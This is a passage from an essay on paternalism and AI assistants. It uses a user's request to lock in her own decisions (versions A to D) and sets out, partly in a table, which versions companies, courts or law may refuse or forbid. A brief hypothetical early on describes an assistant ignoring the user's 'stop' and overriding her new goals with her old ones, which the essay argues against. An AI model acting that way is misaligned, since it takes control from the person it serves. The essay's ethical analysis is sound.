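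Some writers try to avoid paternalism by distinguishing "consented guidance", in which the user authorizes the system to help her live up to her own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals. They compare a good assistant to a lawyer or doctor, whose client benefits from expert judgment but keeps the final choice.

Ana's request shows that consent alone cannot draw this line. She has authorized version D, and her stated long-term goal is to stop deciding. If she later says "stop", an assistant trained on the first principle might treat this as a short-term preference and continue. But Laukkonen and colleagues' second principle is that users must remain able to decide which goals the system pursues, and Ana would lose that ability under version D. This principle has to limit the first, or the assistant could use her old goals to override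 every new one.

An assistant could resist a good deal within a task and still let Ana end it. If she has asked for help with saving and then wants a motorcycle, the assistant can remind her of her plan. If she decides to dismiss the assistant, it should not treat that decision as another impulse to manage. Laukkonen and colleagues do not answer the general question, including what a system should do when its view of someone's long-term good sharply contradicts what that person says she wants.

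### The three refusals and Ana's four versions

Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides participants in the modern debate into coercive paternalists such as Conly, libertarian paternalists who rely on nudges, and antipaternalists. That division is too coarse for Ana's request, because people who agree that the law should not forbid version D can still disagree about whether a court should enforce it. The table applies each position's reasoning to her four versions. Version A has no lock, so a court would have nothing to enforce against her.

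| Position | A company may decline | Courts may refuse to enforce the lock | The law may forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent is enough (Nozick) | A, B, C, D | None | None |
| Soft paternalism (Feinberg's general theory) | A, B, C, D | B, C or D, if the user did not choose it voluntarily | Any version, but only for users whose choice is not voluntary |
| Refusing to take part (Shiffrin) | Any version it has good reason not to assist | D, and C if its terms are grossly unfair | None on this ground |
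| Protecting the later self (Bleeding Heart Libertarians) | A, B, C, D | D, and perhaps C | D, and perhaps C |
| Coercive paternalism (Conly) | Any version that defeats the user's goals | The same | The same |
| Nudges (Sunstein) | Unsettled, but a warning comes first | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Protecting other people | A, B, C, D | C and D | D, and C if a company with a conflict of interest holds the lock |

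Version A is the hardest to justify forbidding. Only a coercive paternalist has a general reason to forbid it, and only if the arrangement would defeat Ana's own goals. Concern for other people could justify reserving particular decisions for her, such as those about her children. A law that required her to make other decisions herself would override her choice about how to use her own time and attention.

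The positions are more evenly divided on version B. The argument from the later self hardly applies, since few people become a different person within a year, and the state already enforces longer commitments. The danger is how much the assistant could do during that year. A legislature could limit what the assistant may sell or sign without changing the lock, which would restrict Ana less than forbidding version B.

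With version C, the terms matter more than the label. A legislature would have to appeal to hard paternalism, or have strong evidence that companies abuse such instructions, to justify forbidding a narrow one such as a fixed pension contribution. Lifelong discretion over everything she earns, by contrast, raises the full conflict of interest.

On almost every position, a company may decline version D. If it declines because it is unwilling to override a competent woman who is telling it to stop, it is not being paternalistic, even on Shiffrin's broad definition. The dispute is over whether the law should also forbid a willing company to accept. If Ana has passed every reasonable test, protecting her from herself is a poor reason for such a ban. Better reasons are to protect people whom no test will catch and to limit the power a company would gain over customers who can never leave. Both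 reasons depend on facts that could change, such as how well companies can verify consent and who controls the assistants.
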